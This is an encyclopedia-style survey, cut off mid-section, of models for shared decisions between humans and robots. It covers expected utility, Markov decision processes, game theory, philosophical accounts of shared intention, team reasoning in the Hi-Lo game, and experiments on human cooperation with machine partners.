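# Shared decisions between humans and robots: models of joint choice, trust, delegation and responsibility

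## What makes a decision shared, and what a model of it must specify

Shared decisions between humans and robots are choices that neither the person nor the machine settles alone, such as which of two cars goes first at a junction, where an assistive arm moves when both its user and its software steer it, or who picks up the wine glass when a person and a robot clear a table. The topic spans robotics, decision theory, philosophy and law. "Robot" here means any artificial agent that selects actions itself, though most of the examples have a body.

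A shared decision is a choice whose outcome depends on selections by both a human and a robot, each able to respond to the other. If a person clears a table with tongs, only she selects anything, so the tongs are a tool. If a robot arm clears the table in a fixed order while she stands by with a stop button, she responds to the arm but it does not respond to her, so she is supervising a machine. If the arm clears the table while she washes up at the sink, both make selections, but neither's result depends on what the other picks. They are working side by side, and the arm only has to keep out of her way. The decision becomes shared once the arm chooses its next object based on what she did about the last one, and she acts based on where the arm is going.

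Some researchers define the subject more narrowly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies of people working with relatively autonomous agents, excluding studies in which people merely used an AI-supported tool. They also required a shared goal, which a shared decision does not need. A driver on the motorway and an autonomous car merging in front of her have different goals but still jointly decide who goes first.

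### Expected utility and the table-clearing case

Most models of such choices start from expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it is better to take it. The better choice depends on the sizes of these values as well as their ranking, because if they were 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would rank in the same order but leaving the umbrella would be better, by 4.4 to 4.

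Expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to choose under uncertainty, but it has rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on these rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to expected utility.

A small case from Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, is enough to try out most of the models. Three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass stand on a table. A robot arm reaches for one of them. The person sees where it is heading and either lets it go on or takes the object herself, and the two repeat this until the table is clear. They score as a team:

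| | Bottle | Can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes the object | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottles are sealed, so dropping one does no harm, but a dropped can spills and a dropped glass breaks. It is better for the robot to succeed than for the person to intervene, because that saves the person effort.

Let p be the probability that the robot succeeds. Letting it go on with the can is worth 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4, and taking the can is worth 0, so the person should let the robot go on when p is above 2/3. For the glass, letting it go on is worth 3p − 9(1 − p) = 12p − 9, which is positive when p is above 3/4. For a bottle, the value is p, so she should let the robot go on if it has any chance of success. In general, if success gains G and failure loses L, the threshold is L/(G + L).

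These thresholds depend on the zeros in the bottom row. If we subtracted one point for the person's effort in taking the glass, she should tolerate a success probability as low as 2/3 before stepping in.

The person puts her own estimate of p into the formula, and that estimate may be wrong. Suppose the arm succeeds with the glass nine times in ten, so letting it continue is worth 1.8. If she estimates 0.7, she calculates −0.6, takes the glass, and gives up the 1.8. The opposite mistake is worse. If the true figure is 0.5 and she believes it is 0.9, she lets the arm continue at an expected loss of 3. Research on trust in robots is largely about this gap between the machine's ability and the person's estimate of it.

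### Policies, hidden states and games

Clearing the whole table requires a policy, a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation it can be in. "Take the glass and leave the rest to the arm" is a policy for the person. A robot's policy is usually computed in a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states (at the table, which objects remain), acts, a probability for each next state given the present state and act, and normally a reward. Earlier states and acts don't affect that probability. In a block-stacking example from *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (Muvvala, Wells and colleagues, 2024), an arm that tries to grasp the blue block succeeds with probability 0.9 and fails with probability 0.1. A good policy takes the possible failure into account in advance.

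Often part of the state is hidden, and the model is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP). The agent acts on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) uses the standard example of an agent facing two doors. Behind one is a treasure with a reward of 10, and behind the other is a tiger with a penalty of 100. Listening has a penalty of 1 and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After one listen, opening the more promising door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so it is better to listen again. If the second sound agrees with the first, the probability of being right rises to about 0.97 and the expected value of opening rises to about 6.7. At the table, the hidden part of the state is the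 person's opinion of the robot, and the robot can learn about it by reaching for an inexpensive object.

Game theory applies when the other party has its own aims and expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. Mass and slope are enough to plan the kick for the rock, but the person may see the kick coming, dodge, and retaliate. A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a utility function for each player that assigns a value to every combination of strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

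A Nash equilibrium is stable, but its outcome can be poor. Suppose there is time for only one reach, the arm succeeds with any object 90% of the time, and both parties know this. An uninterrupted reach is worth 0.9 for a bottle, 1.4 for the can and 1.8 for the glass. In one equilibrium, the arm reaches for the glass and the person lets it. But suppose her policy is to take the glass if the arm reaches for it, and to leave everything else alone. The arm's best reply is then to reach for the can, for 1.4. She gains nothing by changing her policy on the glass, because the arm never reaches for it. This is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, though it is worth 0.4 less than the best one. Backward induction, which starts at the last move and works back, rules it out, because if the arm did reach for the glass, she would do better to let it continue.

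### Five things to settle

Before applying any of this to a particular human and robot, the modeller has to decide how many agents there are, whose utility counts, who knows what, who makes the final decision, and who is responsible for the outcome.

*Robot Safe Interaction System for Intelligent Industrial Co-Robots* (2018) treats both humans and robots as agents, but counts robots that share a central decision maker as a single agent. Two robot arms clearing a table under one planner are therefore one agent, and the person working with them is another.

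Chen and colleagues give the team one common reward, which is convenient but not always accurate. Suppose the glass belonged to the person's grandmother, and the person loses 30 points rather than 9 if it breaks. Her threshold is then 30/33, about 0.91. If the arm succeeds 90% of the time, the common payoffs favour letting it continue, but hers favour stopping it. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) allows for such differences by giving the human and the robot separate reward functions. Adding the two together raises an old problem, because if utilities measure each party's own preferences, nothing fixes how many of Alice's points equal one of Bob's. And since somebody chose the robot's points and wrote them into it, it is fair to ask whether they should count for anything except as a guess at the person's.

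The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes incomplete information, which is ignorance of the game itself, such as the other player's payoffs, from imperfect information, which is ignorance of moves already made. At the table, no moves are hidden, because the person sees every reach. But she may not know how often the arm succeeds, and the arm has no direct access to her estimate. A model can also give one party more information by design. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, the robot knows both sets of payoffs and the human knows only her own.

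The person at the table makes the final choice because she acts after seeing the robot reach. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021) allows the human to be either a leader, who acts with the robot's response in mind, or a follower, who responds to the robot. In the games of Muvvala and colleagues, the person's moves take priority over the arm's, except while the gripper is grasping or placing an object, which nobody can interrupt. Once the fingers start to close on the wine glass, she can no longer stop the arm from taking it. This limit might be unacceptable in some fields. Wang and colleagues hold that humans must keep ultimate authority over decisions in healthcare and aviation.

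The formal tools do not specify who is responsible for the outcome. The definition of a stochastic game in Muvvala and colleagues lists states, the acts of both parties, the transition probabilities, and a function that assigns control of each state to one player or the other, but it includes nothing that assigns blame. If the arm drops the glass after the person has let it continue, the team loses 9 points, and nothing in the model divides that loss among the person, the arm and the firm that built it. Rockbach, Fuchs and Bennewitz (2025), in *An Approach to Joint Hybrid Decision Making Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, observe that high-level authority and responsibility often remain with the human. That is a fact about institutions, which the modeller has to add to the model separately.

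### Three models of one reach

In the earlier example of a single reach, the arm succeeds 90% of the time. If the person believes it succeeds 70% of the time for every object, which object the arm should reach for then depends on how its designer models her.

The simplest way to model the person is to treat her as part of the robot's environment, like friction. The designer records how often people step in. In an invented example, they take the bottle one time in ten, the can five times in ten and the glass six times in ten. Multiplying the chance that nobody steps in by the value of the reach if nobody does gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the bottle, 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.70 for the can and 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72 for the glass, so the arm reaches for a bottle.

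Such a model can still include the human's reactions to the robot. In *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2017), the probability distribution over the human's next act depends on the whole history of the interaction and on the robot's own next act. But the model leaves out the human's aims. Muvvala and colleagues object to MDP models for this reason, since they have room for only one strategic agent and make the human mechanical. The omission matters when the situation changes. If a plastic cup replaces the wine glass, the old frequencies are useless until somebody collects new ones. With fixed frequencies, the order of clearing also hardly matters, because each object comes up once and the undiscounted total is the same in any order. Order matters if the way the arm handles a bottle changes what the person does about the glass, which is the idea behind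 the experiments of Chen and colleagues.

A game derives her response from her payoffs and beliefs. At an estimate of 0.7, letting the arm go on is worth −0.6 to her for the glass and 0.2 for the can, so she will take the glass herself and leave the can to the arm. An arm that has her payoffs and her estimate reaches for the can, worth 1.4. If the plastic cup replaces the glass, the designer only has to change one payoff to get the new prediction. People are less exact than this, and *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* includes a parameter β for how closely the human follows her own objective. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches a perfect optimiser. With the same kind of formula and β = 1, a person who expects −0.6 from letting the arm go on with the glass still lets it go on about 35% of the time.

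Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives three reasons against expecting people to solve the full game: the computation is intractable, a game between players with different rewards has many equilibria and the robot cannot tell which one the person has in mind, and people do not make everyday decisions that way. Her group instead assumed that the person takes the robot's plan as fixed and chooses the best response to it. In a driving simulator, a car that planned on this assumption would sometimes merge in front of a human driver, expecting the driver to slow down. It earned significantly more reward than a car that treated drivers as obstacles. This was the car's own reward, so the result is not evidence that the drivers were better off.

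These two models differ less than they appear to. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that other agents' acts are "just facts about an uncertain world". Once the designer has fixed a rule for how the person responds, the arm faces an MDP again, and the game explains the probabilities in it.

The remaining option is to treat the pair as one group agent that chooses both acts together. The best combination, worth 1.8, is to reach for the glass and let the arm go on. Her doubts no longer affect the choice, since the pair has one estimate and one set of payoffs. The closest equivalent in robotics is for the robot to compute a plan for both parties and carry out its own part. Dragan compares this to pretending that the person is some extra degrees of freedom that the robot can actuate. Whether two parties can form an agent in any fuller sense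 is a question about shared intention.

The joint plan does worst with this person. The arm reaches for the glass, she takes it, and the team scores 0. Reaching for the bottle would have scored 0.9, and the can 1.4. Dragan reports a partial remedy. In an online study, 234 participants solved route-planning puzzles with a robot avatar. One version of the robot kept to its original joint plan whatever the person did, and another computed a new one each time the person reached a target. Teams with the replanning robot finished significantly faster, and participants preferred it, especially at the beginning. If the table task involved more than one reach, the arm would replan for the can and the bottles once the glass was gone, but it would still assume that she will do her part.

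## Shared intention and team reasoning

A robot arm that plans for two and carries out its own half has to assume that the person will do the other half. Among people, that assumption usually rests on a shared intention, the state of mind or commitment that makes several agents' acts one joint activity. The philosophers Michael Bratman, Margaret Gilbert and Raimo Tuomela each gave an influential account of shared intention, but all three wrote about people. How far a robot can share an intention depends on which account one accepts.

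Several people can intend the same joint result without sharing an intention. In *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig imagines four neighbours around a courtyard who practise the national anthem at 6 pm with their windows open. Each knows that the other three will sing, but not that they know she will too. Each intends that the four of them sing together, and plans to bring this about by joining in. At six they sing together, but they don't do so together intentionally.

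### Bratman's interlocking intentions

Bratman, in his book *Shared Agency* (2014), tries to build what is missing out of ordinary individual intentions and beliefs. As Ludwig sets them out, the following conditions together suffice for two parties to share an intention to do something, such as clearing the table:

- Intention: each intends that they clear it, by way of both parties' intentions to do so, by responding to each other's plans and acts, and so by way of sub-plans that mesh.
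- Belief: each believes that they will clear it if those intentions last, and that each intention lasts only as long as the other does.
- Interdependence: the intentions really do depend on each other in this way.
- Common knowledge: each party knows all of this, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Clearing the table counts as a joint activity only if the shared intention also leads to it through each party's open responses to what the other plans and does. Sub-plans mesh when they can all succeed together. The person and the robot arm may both intend that the table gets cleared, but their sub-plans do not mesh if the person means to load the dishwasher and the arm means to put everything in the sink.

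Whether the arm can meet the intention condition depends on what an intention is. For Bratman, an intention controls conduct, resists reconsideration, and poses problems for further planning. This account defines an intention by what it does, and planning software can do much of this. The arm can store "the two of us clear the table" as a goal, keep to it unless something important changes, and work out which objects to pick up. Interdependence is also easy to program on the arm's side, since the arm only has to stop when the person abandons the task.

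Common knowledge is harder to establish between a human and a robot than between two people. Clodic, Pacherie and colleagues (2017), in *Key Elements for Human-Robot Joint Action*, consider a human and a robot stacking four blocks and putting a pyramid on top. If the robot drops a block on the human's side, she has to decide whether to put it on the stack or hand it back. Two people could settle this by relying on many shared assumptions. A person facing a robot often has poor intuitions about what it can see or do, and the robot has trouble telling what she takes for granted.

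Ludwig argues that a shared intention may not require common knowledge or the belief and interdependence conditions. When the stakes are high, people can reasonably form the interlocking intentions even if they have little confidence that they will succeed or that the others will persist. If they do succeed, they seem to have acted together intentionally, so the interlocking intentions alone must have been enough for a shared intention.

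Ludwig also thinks that shared intention does not require sub-plans to mesh perfectly. Suppose Sue and Jake agree to paint half a house each, but Jake misunderstands where to start. They paint until they meet each other's work and the house is finished. Surely they painted it together, although their sub-plans differed. By contrast, two gangsters from rival families may each intend that they go to New York together, each planning to lock the other in the boot of his car. They do not share an intention to go. Ludwig admits that it is difficult to draw the line between such cases.

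If Ludwig is right, shared intention does not require the condition that the arm was least likely to meet. The remaining conditions still exclude some robots. An arm that clears the glass by pushing the person's hand out of the way intends the right result and relies on her being there, but its plan works against hers.

### Joint commitment and the we-mode

Gilbert's *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022) starts from the fact that people who act together can hold each other to doing so. Suppose José and Marta are walking to the bank together, and José suddenly stops. Marta can demand that he keep walking and rebuke him for stopping, but it is not obvious that a bystander could. If José wants to go home, he needs Marta's agreement first.

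Gilbert explains acting together by joint commitment. Two people have a collective goal when they are jointly committed to endorse it as a body, meaning that their combined actions should imitate those of a single endorser. In the basic case, they create the commitment by openly expressing their readiness for it, and it is common knowledge between them that they have done so. Normally, neither can cancel the commitment alone, and each has an obligation to the other to act in accordance with it. People act together when each acts in light of such a commitment in order to promote the goal.

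Parts of Gilbert's account suit a robot surprisingly well. Gilbert does not require people with a collective goal to have matching personal goals. Marta and José can have the collective goal of getting to the bank even if, privately, Marta plans to start a quarrel halfway and José plans to complain about his knee. So the arm's lack of personal interest in a clear table does not rule out a collective goal. Neither does a stop button that lets the person leave whenever she likes, because Gilbert allows the parties to build such an exit into their understanding from the start, as two acquaintances do if they walk up Fifth Avenue together for as long as it suits them both.

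The main obstacle to treating the person and the arm as jointly committed is the obligations that Gilbert's account requires. If they were jointly committed and the person left with the table half cleared, without any understanding that she may, the arm would have the standing to demand that she come back. A designer can make it beep at her, but the beep would have no more authority than a fridge's open-door alarm. If the arm stops, she can shout at it, but a rebuke in Gilbert's sense presupposes that the arm owed her the work. She may well have a complaint against the firm that sold it to her, but that complaint rests on a different relationship.

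Tuomela distinguishes two ways of pursuing a common goal, which Hakli (2016) explains in *Team Reasoning and Group Agency*. In the I-mode, people reason from their own attitudes and are committed only to themselves. In the we-mode, they regard the group as an agent that has its own attitudes and selects among joint actions, and they do their parts as if they were its limbs. A helpful person who adopts the group's goal can still be in the I-mode if she pursues it as she would a private goal.

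Tuomela's *Response to Kirk Ludwig's paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning* lists three marks of the we-mode: group reason, collectivity and collective commitment. A robot arm can act for a group reason in the sense that its software derives its acts from the pair's goal. Collectivity requires that if the goal is satisfied for one member, it is satisfied for all. Clearing a table meets this condition, because a clear table is clear for everyone. Collective commitment, in which each member is committed to the others, raises the same problem as Gilbert's obligations.

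Clodic and colleagues point out that all three accounts require participants to have demanding mental capacities, and they take the variety of accounts as evidence that shared intentions come in more than one form. That seems right for robots, since the arm can do much of the planning that Bratman describes but can take on very few of the obligations that Gilbert and Tuomela describe.

### Weaker conditions for machines

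One response is to lower the requirements for joint action. In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby reject two reasons for denying that machines can act jointly. Donald Davidson held that having even one intention requires a web of beliefs. Nobody can intend to pour coffee, for instance, without believing that coffee is a liquid and that liquids can be poured. But infants and some animals seem to take part in joint actions without such a web, and a sharp line between having it and lacking it would mean that children could not acquire it gradually. John Searle held that intentionality is biological, like digestion. Strasser and Wilby reply that biological agency may be only one kind of agency.

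They conclude that there is a middle ground between using a tool and acting with another person. In a minimal joint action, the human and the machine meet different conditions. The machine can be fully rational in choosing means, and even better at it than the human, but it does not evaluate or reconsider ends, and it is competent only within the domain its designers had in mind. Taking the "AI-stance" means expecting this combination of abilities and limits from the machine.

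Strasser and Wilby acknowledge that this raises a difficulty. Bratman holds that true collaborators must both intend the end, so two people making hollandaise sauce aren't collaborating if one of them does it at gunpoint. It isn't clear that any machine intends an end. But comparing the robot arm to the coerced cook is imperfect, because the threat overrides the cook's own ends, whereas the arm has no competing ends. The line between means and ends is also not sharp. A system that turns "tidy up in here" into a list of sub-goals helps determine, in a small way, what the end is.

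Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, attributes less to machines. On his theory, two men jointly lift a piano onto a truck if each lifts his end intentionally and in the belief that the other is doing his part, both have the goal of getting the piano onto the truck, and each correctly believes that the other meets these conditions. Neither can achieve the goal alone, so each has it only because the other does.

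Miller then replaces one or both of the men with robots. A robot has no beliefs and no ends, only a function that somebody programmed into it. It can still adjust to its partner's movements and do its part to serve that function. When a person lifts one side for her end and a robot lifts the other for its function, the same event realises both the end and the function. Miller calls what robots do together "joint doings", which resemble joint actions but strictly aren't. A robot that repeatedly moves furniture in a warehouse, and responds to some changes in conditions, might even occupy a simple organisational role. He denies that it could be a police officer or a teacher, because rights and duties, many of them moral, partly define those roles, and existing robots can't recognise a duty or act for its sake.

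Miller's distinction between an action and a doing matters little when a robot arm is clearing a table, but it matters when the partner also has to know when to stop. Two removal men will stop if they find out that the piano they are moving belongs to somebody else, whereas a robot will stop only if its designers anticipated that situation.

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) goes much further than either, arguing that a human and a machine can together form a genuine collective agent. It proposes three criteria: the parts must have aligned goals, contribute complementary abilities, and interact stably. The machine need not be conscious, because the criteria concern what the whole system can do. One example is a flood rescue team of drones and human operators, in which the software departs from its protocol to evacuate people first.

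The criteria may count too many systems as agents. A scholar who writes a paper with the help of a search engine would seem to form an agent with the search company's servers. The paper answers that a component belongs to the agent only if it is inseparably integrated into the system's processing and indispensable to it. But this stricter test excludes most of the pairs that interest roboticists. The person at the table could clear it without the arm, so the arm is dispensable and the pair is not an agent. The flood example isn't decisive either, because software that maximises lives saved would also drop a protocol that got in the way, even if no collective agent were involved.

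A model should include a "we" only if reasoning as a "we" settles some choice that individual reasoning cannot. Game theorists have proposed a possible example.

### The Hi-Lo game

Suppose a person and a robot arm have time to lift only one of two objects on a table: a loaded tray, worth 3 to the team, or a bread board, worth 1. Lifting either object takes both of them, one at each end, and each must choose an object before seeing the other's choice. If they choose differently, nothing gets lifted.

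| | Arm: tray (High) | Arm: board (Low) |
|---|---|---|
| Person: tray (High) | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Person: board (Low) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Hi-Lo game. Both parties want exactly the same thing and both know it. Almost anyone would take the tray.

Standard game theory can't explain why. Both taking the tray is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both taking the board, because a party who switched to the tray alone would get 0 rather than 1. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each party chooses at random. If the arm takes the tray with probability q, the person expects 3q from the tray and 1 − q from the board. These are equal at q = 1/4, and by symmetry the person also takes the tray with probability 1/4. They then both lift the tray 1/16 of the time and the board 9/16 of the time, so each expects 3/16 + 9/16 = 3/4, which is less than the 1 each would get if they settled on the board.

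Best-reply reasoning does not determine which pure equilibrium to play. The person should take the tray if the arm will take the tray, and the board if it will take the board, but the arm's choice depends on what it predicts she will do. Repeating this reasoning gives neither of them a reason to start by assuming that the other will take the tray.

Hakli contrasts Hi-Lo with the problem of meeting somebody in a city without having agreed on a place. Every place is equally good if both people go there. When people solve this problem, they do so by picking a place that stands out, and it would be very hard to program a robot with the same sense of what stands out. In Hi-Lo, one solution is strictly better for both players, and people nearly always find it. Hakli warns that robots built on standard game theory alone would not coordinate in the way people find natural.

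In practice, the problem often disappears because the person can see the arm. If it reaches for the tray first, her best reply is to take the other end, and backward induction gives the payoff of 3. Hi-Lo matters when the parties act at the same moment or out of each other's sight. A designer could add the rule "if one equilibrium is better for everyone, play it", and the arm would take the tray, but the rule does not explain why a rational agent should follow it.

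### Bacharach's schema

Team reasoning is an attempt at the explanation. The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed it in the 1990s. A team reasoner asks "what should we do?", finds the best combination of acts and does her own part in it. In Bacharach's version, which Hakli reproduces, S is a group, U is a measure of how good each result is for the group, and A is a combination of acts, one for each member. A member reasons like this:

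1. I belong to S.
2. It is common knowledge in S that every member identifies with S.
3. It is common knowledge in S that every member wants U to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge in S that A, and nothing else, makes U as high as possible.
5. So I should do my part in A.

At the table, S is the person and the arm, U is the team's score, and A is both of them taking the tray. The person concludes that she should take the tray, and an arm running the same reasoning takes it too. Neither has to predict the other's choice before choosing.

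Bacharach distinguished two changes in a person who comes to reason this way. Her preferences change, so that she ranks outcomes by their value to the group. Her idea of who is choosing also changes, from "I" to "we". Hi-Lo shows that the change in preferences isn't enough, because the parties already have identical payoffs and, under best-reply reasoning, each one's best choice still depends on the other's.

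We can stipulate that the arm belongs to the group, and its designer can make it maximise U. But the premises also require the person to believe that the arm reasons as a member of the team, the arm's software to represent that she believes this, and so on through higher levels of belief. The fourth premise implies that U has a unique maximum, so if the tray and the board were both worth 3, the schema would recommend nothing.

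A more basic objection concerns the common knowledge that the person and the arm identify with the team. If this gives her good reason to expect the arm to take the tray, then taking it too is already her best reply in the ordinary sense, and team reasoning adds nothing. If it doesn't, she may take the tray alone. The best answer seems to be that she expects the arm to take the tray because she expects it to reason as a team member, and that expectation makes sense only if an agent could reason this way without first predicting what the other will do.

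### Does the schema need a group agent?

In 2010, Hakli, Tuomela and a third co-author summarised the we-mode argument: "we" intend to maximise group utility, only both playing High does so, and therefore I will play High. Ludwig replied in *Methodological Individualism, The We-mode, and Team Reasoning* (2016). According to Hakli, Ludwig noticed that nothing in this argument requires a group agent. The conclusion seems to follow just as well if "you and I" replaces "we" in the first premise. Ludwig also claims more broadly, in Tuomela's summary, that an account built from individuals' attitudes can plausibly satisfy all three marks of the we-mode.

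Hakli grants that the original wording was misleading and revises it. Real agents intend to reach goals, not to maximise utility functions, which are a theorist's device for describing their choices. When agents can reach a goal in several ways, rationality requires them to choose the best one. The pair at the table intends to lift something together, which it can do if both take the tray or both take the board. The pair prefers the tray, so it selects that option, and each member then does its part.

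Hakli thinks an individualist can't take the step of selecting an outcome. If there is only "you and I", the person can choose between her own two acts, and the robot arm between its two, but neither has the option "both take the tray". Even if both prefer that outcome, nothing follows about what either should do. The choice has to be between outcomes, and only the group can make that choice.

Ludwig can avoid this by having each party intend that the two of them get the best result. They can then satisfy the intention only by both taking the tray, so each has to do its half. Hakli accepts that this reasoning is valid, but classes it as ordinary reasoning about a necessary means. It applies only when there is exactly one way to satisfy the intention.

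The disagreement is smaller for a programmer than it sounds. A few lines of code can list the four combinations, find the one with the highest score and output the arm's part. This program contains no group agent, and Hakli says that robots need no agents beyond the individuals, only the ability to represent a group's attitudes. An individualist could describe the same code as a rule that each party follows and expects the other to follow.

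Hakli's position has more force when the robot has to predict people. If a person thinks "we're taking the tray", a model containing only her private intentions and her forecasts of what the robot arm will do omits the thought that motivates her. This is a good reason to include group attitudes in the robot's model of the human, but it doesn't show that the human and the robot together make up an agent.

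### When the partner is unreliable

Bacharach's premises assume that everyone does their part, but robots sometimes fail. If the arm takes the tray with probability q, the tray is the person's better choice only when 3q > 1 − q, or q > 1/4. With q = 0.2, she should take the board, for an expected payoff of 0.8 rather than 0.6. The threshold is easy to meet, since even an arm whose planner works half the time, and otherwise picks an object at random, takes the tray with probability 0.75.

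The threshold for q rises if a mismatch does damage. Suppose the tray spills if either party lifts it alone, and the team then loses 4. For the person, the tray is worth 3q − 4(1 − q) and the board (1 − q) − 4q, so the tray is better when q is above 5/12. However bad the spill, this threshold stays below one half, because she can cause a mismatch by choosing the board as easily as by choosing the tray. If the team loses 4 only when she lifts the tray alone, say because she hurts her back, choosing the board carries no risk of this loss and the threshold is 5/8.

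Unreliability also makes team reasoning differ from best-reply reasoning, even with the original payoffs. Suppose the person always does her part in the plan, while the arm does its part with probability r and otherwise defaults to the board. The plan "both take the tray" is then worth 3r, while "both take the board" is worth 1 because the arm ends up at the board either way. A team should therefore pick the tray only if r is above 1/3.

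Now let r be 0.3. If the arm is set to go for the tray when it works, the person's best reply is also the tray, which yields 0.9 rather than 0.7. If she is going for the tray, a working arm should too. This is an equilibrium, since neither can improve on 0.9 by changing plans alone, but they would have got 1 if both had planned on the board. Bacharach called team reasoning "circumspect" when it allows for members who may fail to play their part. Here it is more cautious than individual reasoning, which one might not expect from a theory designed to get people to choose High.

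### We-mode planning

Most joint tasks require a series of acts. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Planning in the we-mode*, connect team reasoning with planning because in both, an agent judges an act by the larger whole it belongs to. A planner takes the first step of the best plan, even if another step looks better by itself. Similarly, a team reasoner does her part in the best combination of acts, even if she can't show that it is a best reply.

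Many multi-agent planning methods work from the bottom up, with each agent making its own plan and then negotiating with the others until the plans fit together. In we-mode planning, which works from the top down, the agents first find the best plan for the group, and each derives its own part from it. Each agent then carries out its part while watching the others, adjusting and helping where necessary.

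In a human-robot team, the two could agree on how to rank plans by talking or through an interface. Alternatively, the robot could simulate the group's decision. It starts with a ranking from its designer, finds the highest-ranked plan, and checks whether the person's actions fit that plan. If they don't, the robot looks for a new plan consistent with her actions and revises the ranking so that it can predict her better next time. For a robot that helps elderly people, the ranking may give more weight to comfort and easily interpreted movements than to speed.

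This works only if the human and the robot share a goal, rank plans in the same way, and can observe each other's acts. The earlier table-clearing example shows how much depends on the ranking. The table holds three bottles, a can and a glass, and the arm succeeds 90% of the time. This time, the person and the arm work simultaneously, each object takes one step, and the team loses 1 point for every step until the table is clear. As before, a reach by the arm is worth 0.9 for a bottle, 1.4 for the can and 1.8 for the glass. If the arm takes everything, the plan is worth 5.9 − 5 = 0.9. The best plan gives the arm the glass, the can and one bottle and gives the person two bottles, which is worth 4.1 − 3 = 1.1.

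The bottles are interchangeable, so even this plan has three equally good versions. The parties can settle on one by speaking, or one of them can pick up a bottle and let the other work out the rest of the plan.

A person who thinks the arm succeeds only 70% of the time will rank the plans differently. By her estimate, the arm does best with the bottles and loses points on the glass, so her best plan is to take the can and the glass herself and leave the bottles to the arm. She and the arm are both reasoning correctly as members of a team with one goal, yet both reach for the glass. They will collide unless the arm detects her hand in time to revise its plan.

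This way of planning for human-robot teams is still an outline. Its supporters expect it to reduce the need for communication and make robots easier to predict, but those are conjectures that only experiments can confirm.

### Experiments with machine partners

People's choices in coordination games fit team reasoning well, but as Hakli acknowledges, nobody knows whether people make them by team reasoning, or by any explicit reasoning at all. The best-known experiments on whether people would extend team reasoning to a machine use games in which a player can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner, which is not possible in Hi-Lo.

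In *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) had people play repeated games with a learning algorithm that could send and receive simple messages. The algorithm cooperated with people about as well as people cooperated with each other. Much of this cooperation depended on the messages, since neither the mixed pairs nor the human pairs cooperated often without them. This fits Gilbert's emphasis on openly expressed readiness, although an algorithm that proposes a plan and then keeps to it may succeed simply because it is easy to predict.

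Whether people know their partner is a machine also affects how much they cooperate. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told some participants the truth about whether their partner was a human or a bot, and misled others. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants knew they were playing with a bot.

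In *Algorithm Exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) report nine experiments in which people played one of several games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with either a human or an AI partner. People expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human, but they returned its cooperation less often and exploited it more.

In Bacharach's schema, these participants expected their partner to play its part in the best combination, but they seem to have had a different U. Suppose that mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, and that defecting against a cooperator gives 5 to the defector and 0 to the other. A person who is sure that her partner will cooperate, and who gives the partner's points a weight w relative to her own, values cooperating at 3 + 3w and defecting at 5, so she cooperates if w is above 2/3. She may well give that much weight to a stranger's points but almost none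 to a program's.

This is a mistake if somebody benefits from the program's points, but otherwise it is hard to call it one. For example, a driver who cuts in front of an autonomous car because it will always brake delays the car's passengers.

The tendency also varies by country. In *Human Cooperation with Artificial Agents Varies Across Countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) compared players in Japan and the United States. The Americans exploited artificial partners more than human ones, while the Japanese participants treated the two much alike. A designer who wants to know whether people will treat a robot as one of the team therefore has to consider who those people are as well as what the robot is like.

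## Helping with a goal the robot does not know

Team reasoning works only when both parties know which result is best for the team, and often only the person knows. For example, she may want the robot arm to clear her wine glass, or she may still be drinking from it, and nobody has told the arm which.

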